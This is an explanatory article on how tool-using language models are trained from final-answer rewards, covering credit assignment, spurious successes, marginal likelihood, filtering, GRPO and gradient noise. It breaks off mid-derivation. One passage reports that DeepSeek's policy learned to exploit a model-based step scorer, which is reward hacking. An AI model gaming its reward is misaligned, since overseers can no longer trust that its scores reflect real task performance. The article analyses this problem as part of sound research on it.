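# Training tool-using language models from final answers: how credit reaches the tool calls and why the signal is noisy

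## Tool-using pipelines and what a final answer tells the trainer

While working on a task, a tool-using language model can call outside programs such as a search engine, a calculator, a code interpreter or a booking service. The model writes a request in an agreed format, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the reply to the model's text, and the model continues writing. The model, the tools and the surrounding program together form a tool-using pipeline. Developers commonly train such a pipeline by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely.

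In many tasks the checker can score only the final answer. The searches and calculations that lead to it have no labels of their own, so the model has to learn them from the answer's label, which is called indirect supervision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, describe training on checkable outcomes as the dominant method for models that search repeatedly before answering.

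### Two searches and a subtraction

A model that does not know the dates needs two searches and one calculation to answer the question "How many years after the Brooklyn Bridge did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" In a good attempt, it searches for the Brooklyn Bridge and receives a passage with the opening year, 1883. It then searches for the Golden Gate Bridge and receives a passage with both the year construction began, 1933, and the year the bridge opened, 1937. It sends 1937 − 1883 to a calculator, receives 54, and answers "54". The checker compares this with a stored answer and returns a score of 1.

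A step is one model output together with the tool's reply, if there is one. A rollout is a complete attempt, from the question through all steps to the final answer, and its horizon is the number of steps in it. The attempt above has a horizon of four because it has three steps with a tool call and a last step with only the answer. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. At step $t$, the policy produces the output $a_t$ from the history $h_t$, which consists of the question $x$ and, for every earlier step, the model's output $a$ and the tool's reply $o$.

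Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write the probability of a whole rollout as a product. With $K$ tool calls and a final answer $y$, it is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\, P_{\text{env}}(o_k \mid h_k, a_k) \;\times\; \pi_\theta(y \mid h_{K+1}).$$

Training can change the factors with $\pi_\theta$ in them. The factors $P_{\text{env}}$ describe how the tools respond, and they stay as they are.

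An outcome reward is a single score for a rollout's end result, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a score $r_t$ for an individual step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums the step scores to get a process reward for the whole rollout.

The trainer of the bridge model can read everything in the rollout: both queries, both passages, the subtraction, the answer and its score. But the log has no scores for the individual steps, so nothing in it shows that choosing 1937 over 1933 determined the answer. Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each step contributed to the end result.

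Marvin Minsky gave the classic statement of this problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and he asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" One could give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought that this works only if the decisions are sufficiently independent, and that systems of that kind are weak problem solvers. As a warning, he described a program meant to learn programming by generating random programs of 64 instructions, running them, and using each success to reinforce individual instructions. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together. The same is true of the bridge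 question, where 1883 is of no use without 1937.

### Why trainers score the answer

Checking a final answer, such as comparing "54" with a stored "54", takes almost no computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes outcome rewards as cheap and scalable wherever a checker exists, and process rewards as harder to collect. The difference matters most to small projects. A full training run in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) cost $120 to $140 in rented computing, which would not pay for expert labels on the steps of many rollouts.

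Those labels are expensive because people have to read and think about the rollouts. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) is a test set of tool-using rollouts in which two experts independently labelled every step. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). That agreement is respectable, but the experts still disagreed on about one step in nine, and the more complex interactions caused more of the ambiguity.

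One difficulty is that a step's value depends on its context. A search for the Golden Gate Bridge makes sense at step two but is pointless at step five, when the date is already in the text. The value also depends on the model. *Search-G1* (2026) treats the need for a search as relative to the current policy, since a model that can reliably give the date without searching gains nothing by looking it up. A correct label can therefore become outdated as training changes the model.

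A trainer could have another model score the steps, but the model being trained can exploit the scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, says that rule-based rewards were chosen because they are reliable, and warns that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training progresses. DeepSeek had tried process rewards, which score individual steps, early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company dropped them because fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and the policy learned to exploit the scoring model, which then needed retraining. This experience comes from reasoning in text and may not apply to tool use, where some steps can be checked automatically.

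An outcome reward also leaves the model free to reach the answer in different ways. It might find both bridges on one page, look them up in the opposite order, or put both into a single query, and each route to the right answer gets the same reward of 1. A labeller expecting two searches could easily mark the single query as a mistake. In DeepSeek's training, the model developed habits that no one had prescribed, such as checking its own work.

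The case for final answers is strongest when the answer is short and known in advance. In other tasks, the outcome is also a matter of judgement. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which leaves room for disagreement over whether a table booked through OpenTable counts when the user named Resy. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interlock*, train on office tasks whose result is a set of files. Their judge is a second model that opens the files, compares them with a list of requirements and writes its own test scripts where necessary. The trainer still gets one verdict per rollout, but that verdict takes more work to produce and is open to dispute.

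### How a tool step differs from a line of reasoning

Much of the early experience with outcome rewards comes from mathematics, where the model writes one long response and receives a score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats that setting as a decision problem with a horizon of one. It treats tool use as a partially observable decision process with a longer horizon, in which the model chooses each action from an observation that may omit part of the true state.

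When a model writes the next word of an argument, the new state is the old text plus that word. A tool's reply, however, comes from outside the model and may be random. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists calls that fail or time out, web pages that have changed since the last visit, and code that returns different results on different runs. The second bridge query might return the right passage on Monday and an error message on Tuesday. The policy would then receive different rewards for identical decisions, because of a difference it did not cause.

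Some steps also have effects that no one can undo, such as a payment or a sent message. With a live service, a trainer may therefore be unable to go back and try an alternative, as is easy with a paragraph of algebra. *RLVP* (2026) starts from this irreversible setting and so looks for penalties that a trainer can compute without extra samples.

Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that the state of a tool-using system includes both the text the model can see and the condition of the outside environment, such as files, databases and web sessions. The model learns what is in a file only by opening it. A poor result may therefore come from a bad decision, from missing information that no available action could have supplied, or from a sensible search that happened to find nothing. Zhang notes that most current methods do not distinguish between these causes.

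The same survey gives an example in which the log cannot show even whether a step helped or hurt. In terms of search, suppose a pipeline can use engine A or engine B, and a hidden condition holds in half of all rollouts. The pipeline sends the query to A when the condition holds and to B when it does not, and every rollout succeeds. One possibility is that A always works and B would have failed whenever the condition held, so choosing A over B raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. The log is equally consistent with B always working and A failing whenever the condition does not hold, in which case choosing A lowers the success rate by the same amount. More logs of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases. The example is artificial and does not show how often this happens, but it shows that more logged text will not always reveal how much credit a step deserves.

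It is also harder to check a step in isolation. One can often verify a line of algebra by reading it, but the value of a query depends on what it returns. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final judgement of a solution, then tested whether they had also become better at locating the first wrong step. On tool-using rollouts they improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points, a smaller and less even gain than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that judging a mathematical answer usually means checking each line of the derivation, while a failed tool rollout may contain no clearly invalid step, as when the model fails to make a search it needed.

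Tool rollouts are also long. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Task | Steps | Tokens (word pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated households and shops (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Website tasks (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
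| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Search rollouts vary widely in length. The small agents mentioned above stop after at most 10 steps or 8,192 tokens. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, rollouts averaged between 18 and 36 rounds, depending on the model. The search data in *SearchArt* (2026) contain rollouts of 20 to 149 steps, with 20 to 29 as the largest group. Hao and colleagues trained each of their models on 8,957 successful rollouts containing about 154 million tokens written by the model, so each pass-or-fail result covered about 17,000 tokens on average. The training signal from that result also becomes noisier as the number of steps grows.

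### Four kinds of rollout

The bridge question can go right or wrong in its steps and, separately, in its answer.

| Steps | Answer | What happens | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model finds 1883 and 1937, subtracts, and answers 54. | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | It finds both years, the calculator returns 54, and it writes "45". | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | It searches for the lengths of the bridges, ignores the replies, and answers 54 from memory. | 1 |
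| Wrong | Wrong | It takes 1933, the start of construction, for the opening year and answers 50. | 0 |

The sound rollout and the lucky one receive the same reward as each other, as do the rollout with a writing slip and the one with a misreading. GRPO, the common form of policy-gradient training, gives every step of a rollout the same weight, so it makes the useless searches for bridge lengths more likely and the faultless searches before "45" less likely.

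Rollouts often take good steps before reaching a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues examined a search model trained on outcomes alone and counted the tokens in its searches up to the first reply that contained the answer. Between 38% and 51% of those tokens belonged to rollouts that went on to answer incorrectly. A rollout can also fail for reasons outside the model, as when an agent finds the right product in a web shop and then meets a login wall. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives such a rollout full marks for process and none for outcome.

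A correct final answer reached through wrong, useless or absent tool use is a spurious success. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that an agent can make an unnecessary search, discard the result and still be right, so training on final answers does not remove the habit. Comparing scores with and without tools does not fully expose spurious successes. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that such comparisons cannot distinguish a tool that helped from one that merely coincided with a correct answer.

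To estimate roughly how often this happens, Liu and colleagues checked whether the text a model retrieved contained the answer. For a three-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes, it did for 76.9% of the correct answers, averaged over seven question sets. The remaining 23% or so are not all spurious, because the check only looks for the answer as a string of characters. Neither bridge passage contains "54", so the check would count the model's two good searches as having found nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for yes-or-no questions and some comparisons. They also note that a passage may mention the answer without supporting it.

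"Wrong steps" is also a coarse label. In the last row of the table, the first search and the second query were fine, and the calculator correctly subtracted the numbers it received. One misreading made the final answer wrong, and the reward of 0 applies to the whole rollout. Tao and colleagues also observe that in long searches, failed rollouts often contain useful steps and successful ones contain redundant steps.

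Final answers still provide some information about tool calls, because good steps and good answers tend to occur together over many rollouts. Suppose the model answers correctly in 80% of the rollouts in which it finds both years, and in 20% of the others, by recall. This 60-point gap favours searching, even though any single rollout may be misleading. If the model's recall improves until it is right in 75% of the rollouts without the evidence, the gap shrinks to 5 points, although the searches are as good as before. Liu and colleagues prove that under GRPO, with rewards of 1 and 0, the total credit given to the evidence-finding rollouts in a group is proportional to this gap for a given reward spread and share of such rollouts. If the model is right more often without the evidence than with it, the credit becomes negative and training discourages the rollouts that found the evidence.

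## Three ways to train tool calls from final answers

Good tool calls and right answers tend to occur together, and trainers have three main ways of turning that tendency into changes to the model. All of them aim to raise the success rate $s(x)$, the probability that a fresh rollout on question $x$ ends in the right answer $y$. If $z$ stands for the hidden steps before the answer, such as the two bridge searches and the subtraction, then

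$$s(x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Each term multiplies the probability that the pipeline takes the steps $z$ by the probability that it then gives the right answer. When a model writes its own queries, there are too many possible $z$ to sum over. A trainer can sum over only a few likely candidates and maximise the logarithm of that sum, or sample rollouts and either imitate the correct ones or apply a policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of each rollout according to its reward.

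### Summing over the hidden steps

A probability with an unobserved variable summed out is a marginal probability, so the method based on the sum has the name maximum marginal likelihood. Its objective is

$$J_{\text{ML}} = \sum_x \log \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Much of the experience with this approach comes from semantic parsing, which translates a sentence into a program, such as a database query. Early parsers learned from sentences that experts had paired with programs. Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021) describe in *Toward Code Generation* how researchers replaced those expensive pairs with supervision from results. James Clarke and colleagues trained a parser on a yes-or-no signal about its results, and it was competitive with fully supervised parsers on a set of geography questions. Percy Liang and colleagues trained theirs on questions paired with answers.

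In this setting, the program is the hidden step and its result is the final answer. A program always returns the same result on the same data, so $p(y \mid x, z)$ is 1 for programs with the right result and 0 for the rest. The sum is then the total probability of the programs that return the right result, and *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (Cheng and Lapata, 2018) writes it this way. To find such programs, a parser typically uses beam search, which builds candidates piece by piece and keeps only the most probable partial programs at each point.

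In 2020 two systems applied the same objective to search. REALM, by Kelvin Guu and colleagues at Google, and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), by Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, treat the retrieved document as $z$. A retriever gives each document in a fixed collection a probability, a reader model predicts the answer from the question and a document, and the objective sums over the few most probable documents. RAG kept the document index fixed and trained the reader together with the retriever's question encoder.

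Differentiating the objective shows how credit reaches the retriever. The update to the score of document $z$ is proportional to

$$p(z \mid x, y) - p(z \mid x), \qquad \text{where} \quad p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{s(x)}.$$

A document's score therefore rises if its share of the success exceeds its current probability, so the final answer alone gives each document separate credit. Suppose the retriever gives three documents about the Golden Gate Bridge probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reader's chances of finding the right year from each are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The success rate is 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.31. The second document accounts for 77% of it, so its update is 0.77 − 0.30 = +0.47, while the others get −0.41 and −0.07.

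This precision depends on having a short list. Five candidate documents at each of four searches already make 625 chains to score, and a free-text query is not chosen from a list.

### Programs that are right by accident

A wrong program can produce the right result. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained parsers in *From Language to Programs* on instructions for rearranging small worlds, with only the resulting arrangement as a label. One instruction moves the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. A program that moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1 happens to produce the same arrangement. Semantic-parsing researchers call this a spurious program, an early form of spurious success. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the right result, nearly all of them spurious.

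Training can entrench such programs. The parser explores programs to which it already assigns high probability, so it may never find a correct program that has low probability. A spurious program found early gains probability and is then found more often. In one training example, a parser using ordinary beam search put 89% of its probability on a program that identified the person by position, although the instruction described a shirt and a hat. Averaging over many examples gives some protection. Guu and colleagues point out that correct programs for "yellow hat" share a pattern across examples, while accidental ones have no consistent pattern and may cancel out.

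The danger is greatest when the answer is easy to guess. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) uses true-or-false statements about images of coloured shapes, so a wrong program has about a one-in-two chance of passing on a single image. The data pair each statement with four images, and the chance of passing on all four is one in 16 if the program's errors are independent.

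When Goldman and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed all four images, the best parser judged 85.7% of development examples correctly. Its consistency, the share of statements it judged correctly for all four images, was 67.4%. When they rewarded each image separately, accuracy fell to 58.2% and consistency to 11.2%. Always answering "true" would have given an accuracy of 55.3%. The four-image test was not enough by itself. A parser trained with it from scratch reached only 53.2% accuracy, and the successful parser needed initial training based on 106 hand-annotated sentence patterns.

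The figure of one in 16 also understates how often a nearly correct program passes. A program that checks for "at least two" black blocks instead of "exactly two" is wrong only on images with three or more. If it is right on 90% of images, and its results on different images are independent, it passes all four tests about two times in three.

*Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) gives a general condition for learning a hidden label from something that depends on it. For each input, the distributions of observable results that different hidden labels could produce must be at least a minimum distance apart, a property called separation. Without it, learning can become arbitrarily difficult. Additional signals can separate labels that a single signal cannot distinguish, which is how extra images help. The theorem applies to classification and assumes a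 finite set of labels and a perfect classifier among the candidates, so it is only a guide for models that write free text.

Researchers have tried several other filters, two of them on the same image data:

- **Voting on execution results.** Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, ran the candidate programs for a statement on about 80 images from related examples and discarded those that often disagreed with the majority. Test consistency rose from 74.0% to 75.2%. In a manual check, 99.5% of the discarded programs were spurious, but the filter caught only 40% of the spurious ones. A stricter threshold caught 82% and yet produced a worse parser, perhaps because it removed too many good programs early in training. The vote also relied on a hand-made measure of how well each program matched the words of the statement.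 Without that measure, consistency was 74.1%, almost no gain. On questions about Wikipedia tables, test accuracy rose from 44.4% to 44.8%.
- **Consistency between related statements.** Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, added a reward for translating a shared phrase, such as "yellow object above a black object", in the same way in two statements. It raised consistency by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Redesigning the programming language so that a phrase could keep one translation everywhere helped more: on the public test set, consistency rose from 61.3% to 69.6% before they added the reward.
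- **Reconstructing the question.** Cheng and Lapata, who worked on questions about Freebase, a large database of facts, trained a second model to rebuild the question from the program. They reasoned that a program with the wrong meaning makes this harder.

The largest gains came from changing the task so that fewer wrong programs could produce the right answer. Someone training a search model could similarly pair the same question with documents that state different facts, so that an answer from memory would be wrong for some of them.

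### Imitating the correct rollouts

Filtering needs no sum over candidates. The trainer samples rollouts $\tau$, keeps the set $C(x)$ that ended in the right answer, and maximises

$$J_{\text{filter}} = \sum_x \sum_{\tau \in C(x)} \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x).$$

Here $\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens the model wrote in the rollout. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts.

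TALM, which Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022, applied the idea to tools. It started with a small set of demonstrations, had the model attempt more tasks, added the attempts with acceptable final outputs to the training set, and repeated the cycle. Toolformer, by Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta in 2023, filtered each call separately, without using a final answer. The model inserted calls to tools such as a calculator into ordinary text, and a call stayed in the training data only if its result made the following words sufficiently easier to predict.

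In reasoning tasks, this method is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. ReST and ReST-EM repeat it, sampling each round from the latest model. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning against GRPO, using the same questions and the same checker. The task was to compute an integer by filtering and transforming a range of numbers, without tools. With 19,200 sampled attempts for each method, GRPO led by 8.4 points on easy questions and 9.2 on mixed ones. It led by 10.9 points on questions that the starting model solved only sometimes, but it had more attempts in that comparison.

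Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29.0% of them, the filtered models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts in the mixed set came from hard problems, so the filtered models had few hard examples to learn from. Drawing new samples over three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. These results come from one model and one artificial task, and Chaudhry cites other studies in which training on filtered samples from the current policy came close to GRPO.

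Developers still use filtering alongside reinforcement learning. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system with a separate GRPO-trained model for each of four domains. Its developers collected successful rollouts from these models and fine-tuned on the merged set, partly because GRPO is inefficient at learning from rare correct rollouts. Hao and colleagues apply the same principle to tool use by training on successful office rollouts.

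Supervised examples also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *InfoAgent* (2025) trained a search agent with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. *MemRetriever* (2026) used the same order for a model that searches a long-term memory. Its supervised stage taught the model to reason readably, make valid tool calls and do basic searches, so that the GRPO stage could mainly train decisions such as when there is enough evidence to stop.

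### The policy gradient and GRPO

The policy gradient maximises the success rate itself:

$$J_{\text{PG}} = \sum_x s(x) = \sum_x \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 otherwise. The sum is still too long to compute, but a short calculation turns its gradient into an average that sampling can estimate. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla s(x) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big].$$

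The probability of a rollout is a product of the model's factors $\pi_\theta$ and the tools' factors $P_{\text{env}}$, so its logarithm is a sum. The tools' terms do not contain $\theta$, and their gradient is zero. What remains is

$$\nabla s(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The trainer never has to differentiate through the search engine or the calculator. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The credit problem arises because the formula multiplies every step's term by the same number, $R(\tau)$.

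With rewards of 0 and 1, failed rollouts contribute nothing to this estimate. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline $b$, the expected score, and use $R(\tau) - b$, which gives failures a negative weight and reduces the variance of the estimate. The average gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled rollout, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p] = \nabla \sum p = 0$.

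GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, takes the baseline from a group of $G$ rollouts on the same question. The advantage of rollout $i$, in the form that *InfoAgent* uses, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the bridge question eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

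Every token that the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, as *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) states for its search agent. If one of the six failures is the attempt that found both opening years and then wrote "45", its two good searches receive the same advantage of −0.58 as the wrong answer.

The rest of the group can partly correct this. If the same good search appears in both successes and in four of the six failures, its advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 ≈ +1.15, so the net signal reinforces it. If it appears in all eight rollouts, the total is zero, and GRPO gives almost no signal about it, however useful it was. The cancellation is only approximate in versions that average over each rollout's tokens, because a token in a short rollout then counts for more. If all eight rollouts succeed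 or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no outcome signal.

### Search-R1 and the masking of tool output

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard recipe for training search this way. The model receives a short instruction to reason, put any query between a pair of search markers, and put its final answer between another pair. Each query retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A rollout ends when the model answers or has taken four actions.

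The reward is 1 if the answer matches the stored one exactly and 0 otherwise. There is no reward for searching, for good queries or for correct formatting, and the reward takes no account of whether the passages support the answer. With GRPO, the recipe maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{\sum_t I_{i,t}} \sum_t I_{i,t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

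The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. Clipping the ratio, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, removes the incentive to move a token's probability much more than 20% in the favoured direction from one batch. The last term, weighted by $\beta = 0.001$, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

The factor $I_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens that the search engine returned. This masking of tool output follows from the derivation above, in which the tools' factors drop out. The retrieved passages remain in the text and the model's later words still depend on them, but the loss does not treat them as the model's choices. Without the mask, a successful rollout would train the model to produce the retrieved passages, and a failed one would make accurate Wikipedia text less probable.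 The passages can also be as long as the model's own writing, since the settings allow up to 500 tokens for each.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of the mask by training with and without it. Averaged over seven question sets, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and a three-billion-parameter model scored 0.303 and 0.262. These runs used PPO, an older policy-gradient method in which a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward, supplies the baseline. The mask is also useful in imitation, and *MaskSearch* (2025) hides retrieved tokens from the loss in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

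Training took 500 updates on eight H100 processors. The 7B model scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 for a single retrieval before answering, 0.276 for reinforcement learning without a search engine, and 0.206 to 0.239 for models that were instructed, but not trained, to search repeatedly. The model also learned to search more often as training went on, although only its answers earned a reward. These results are good evidence that models can learn tool use from final answers on questions that need only a few searches.

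In one rollout, the trained model has to find where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. It looks up the perfume, finds Britney Spears, looks up her birthplace, and finds McComb, Mississippi. It then runs a third search for the location of McComb, which it already has. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model checking its own work. In training, the extra search would receive the same advantage as the two that found the answer.

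*Search More, Think Less* (2026) replaces GRPO's baseline with the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. Before computing advantages, it also removes excessively long responses and failures caused by timeouts and server errors, so that the model does not learn from faults in its environment. A badly formatted tool call ends the rollout at once with a reward of 0.

### How the objectives weight the same rollouts

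The table compares the three objectives. The middle columns give the weight of a single rollout in the update for the group of eight attempts with two successes. The last three columns give the average emphasis on a whole question, as a multiple of $\nabla s(x)$, at different success rates when groups are very large.

| Method | Correct rollout | Failed rollout | 1% success | 50% success | 90% success |
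|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.50 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of fresh successes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, baseline 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 10 | 2 | 3.3 |

Marginal likelihood training follows the gradient of $\log s$, which is $\nabla s / s$. Dividing by the success rate $s$ concentrates training on questions that the model rarely solves. Guu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the success rates over questions, while marginal likelihood maximises their product. Success rates of 90% and 10% have the same sum as two rates of 50%, but a much smaller product.

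Imitating successes has the same average direction as the plain policy gradient as long as the successes come from the current model. The directions differ once imitation continues on old samples, because it keeps copying them while the policy gradient draws new rollouts and lowers the probability of the new failures. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions with low or high success rates, including those the model already solves nine times out of ten.

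*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings the first objective back for current models. The logarithm of the success rate can be written as a series:

$$\log s = -\Big[(1-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-s)^3 + \cdots\Big].$$

Keeping only the first term leaves $s - 1$, which has the same gradient as $s$. In this sense, ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood. $(1-s)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, and the method includes more of these terms as the trainer samples more attempts. It can still emphasize a hard question only if at least one attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain only failures.

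Marginal likelihood and the policy gradient also weight the correct rollouts of a single question in proportion to their current probability. A spurious program that is 100 times as probable as the correct one therefore gets about 99% of the weight. Guu and colleagues tested a rule that flattens these weights and, at its extreme, gives every successful program equal weight. With exhaustive search, that extreme is equivalent to imitating each distinct success once. Removing duplicates before fine-tuning, as Chaudhry does, also flattens the weights.

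No weighting was best in all three worlds. With the same search for candidates, equal weights raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in the world where people wear coloured shirts and hats, but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in a world of geometric figures. Policy-gradient weights scored below 1% in every world with that search, although REINFORCE with its own random exploration scored about the same as marginal likelihood. These parsers started with random parameters and almost no successes, so the differences may be smaller for a pretrained model. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) later combined such update rules into one general equation.

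### When each route is the better choice

Marginal likelihood works well when the hidden step is a choice from a short list and the trainer can compute the probability of the right answer given each option. Choosing one passage from ten, or one tool from five, meets both conditions. The trainer can then assign credit to each option separately, without sampling. The method becomes impractical when the model writes its own queries over several steps, or when trying an option means making a payment or sending a message.

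Filtering is the simplest of the three to run. It needs only a checker and ordinary fine-tuning software, and it can reuse logs from a stronger model or from a service that is too slow or expensive to call during training. It works well for teaching a model the format of tool calls, preserving rare successes, and combining the skills of several models. It teaches little about questions that have no successful rollout yet, and it trains the model to repeat every useless search in the successful ones.

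The policy gradient is the better choice when the trainer can safely sample many fresh rollouts and the model already solves some of the questions some of the time. Chaudhry's results suggest that GRPO turned occasional successes into reliable ones. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model already solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved slightly fewer. A model that almost never completes a valid tool call has no such successes to build on, so it needs supervised examples first.

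## Why the noise grows with the number of steps

A batch of rollouts gives only an estimate of the policy gradient, and another batch would give a different one. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how reliable the estimate is. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient over $N$ rollouts, then

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}\,\bar g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar g - \mathbb{E}\,\bar g \rVert^2}.$$

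The numerator is the squared length of the true gradient, and the denominator is the variance of the estimate. With $N$ independent rollouts, the variance is proportional to $1/N$, so doubling the batch doubles the ratio.

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) relates the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to progress in training. For a smooth objective and the best step size, the guaranteed improvement from an update with a noisy gradient is $1/(1 + 1/\text{SNR})$ times that from a noise-free one. Noise halves the guaranteed improvement at a ratio of 1 and leaves about 9% of it at a ratio of 0.1.

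Adding steps can lower the signal-to-noise ratio in three ways: the final score multiplies more terms in the gradient estimate, successes become rarer, or later steps hide the effect of an early one. The first adds noise at most in proportion to the number of steps, while the other two can lower the ratio exponentially as steps are added.

### One score multiplies every step

Write $u_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the term that step $t$ adds to the policy gradient. With outcome reward $R$ and baseline $b$, a single rollout contributes

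$$g = (R - b) \sum_{t=1}^{H} u_t,$$

where $H$ is the horizon. If $R$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, the factor $R - b$ is never larger than 1 in size, so $\lVert g \rVert^2 \le \lVert \sum_t u_t \rVert^2$. Expanding the right-hand side gives the squares $\lVert u_t \rVert^2$ and the cross terms $u_s \cdot u_t$ for pairs of different steps.

The cross terms average to zero. Take an earlier step $s$ and a later step $t$. Once the history $h_t$ is known, $u_s$ no longer varies, and the average of $u_t$ over the possible outputs is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Only the squares remain. If the average squared length of a step's term is at most $B^2$, then

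$$\text{Var}(g) \le \mathbb{E}\lVert g \rVert^2 \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\lVert u_t \rVert^2 \le H B^2,$$

and for a batch of $N$ independent rollouts the variance is at most $HB^2/N$.

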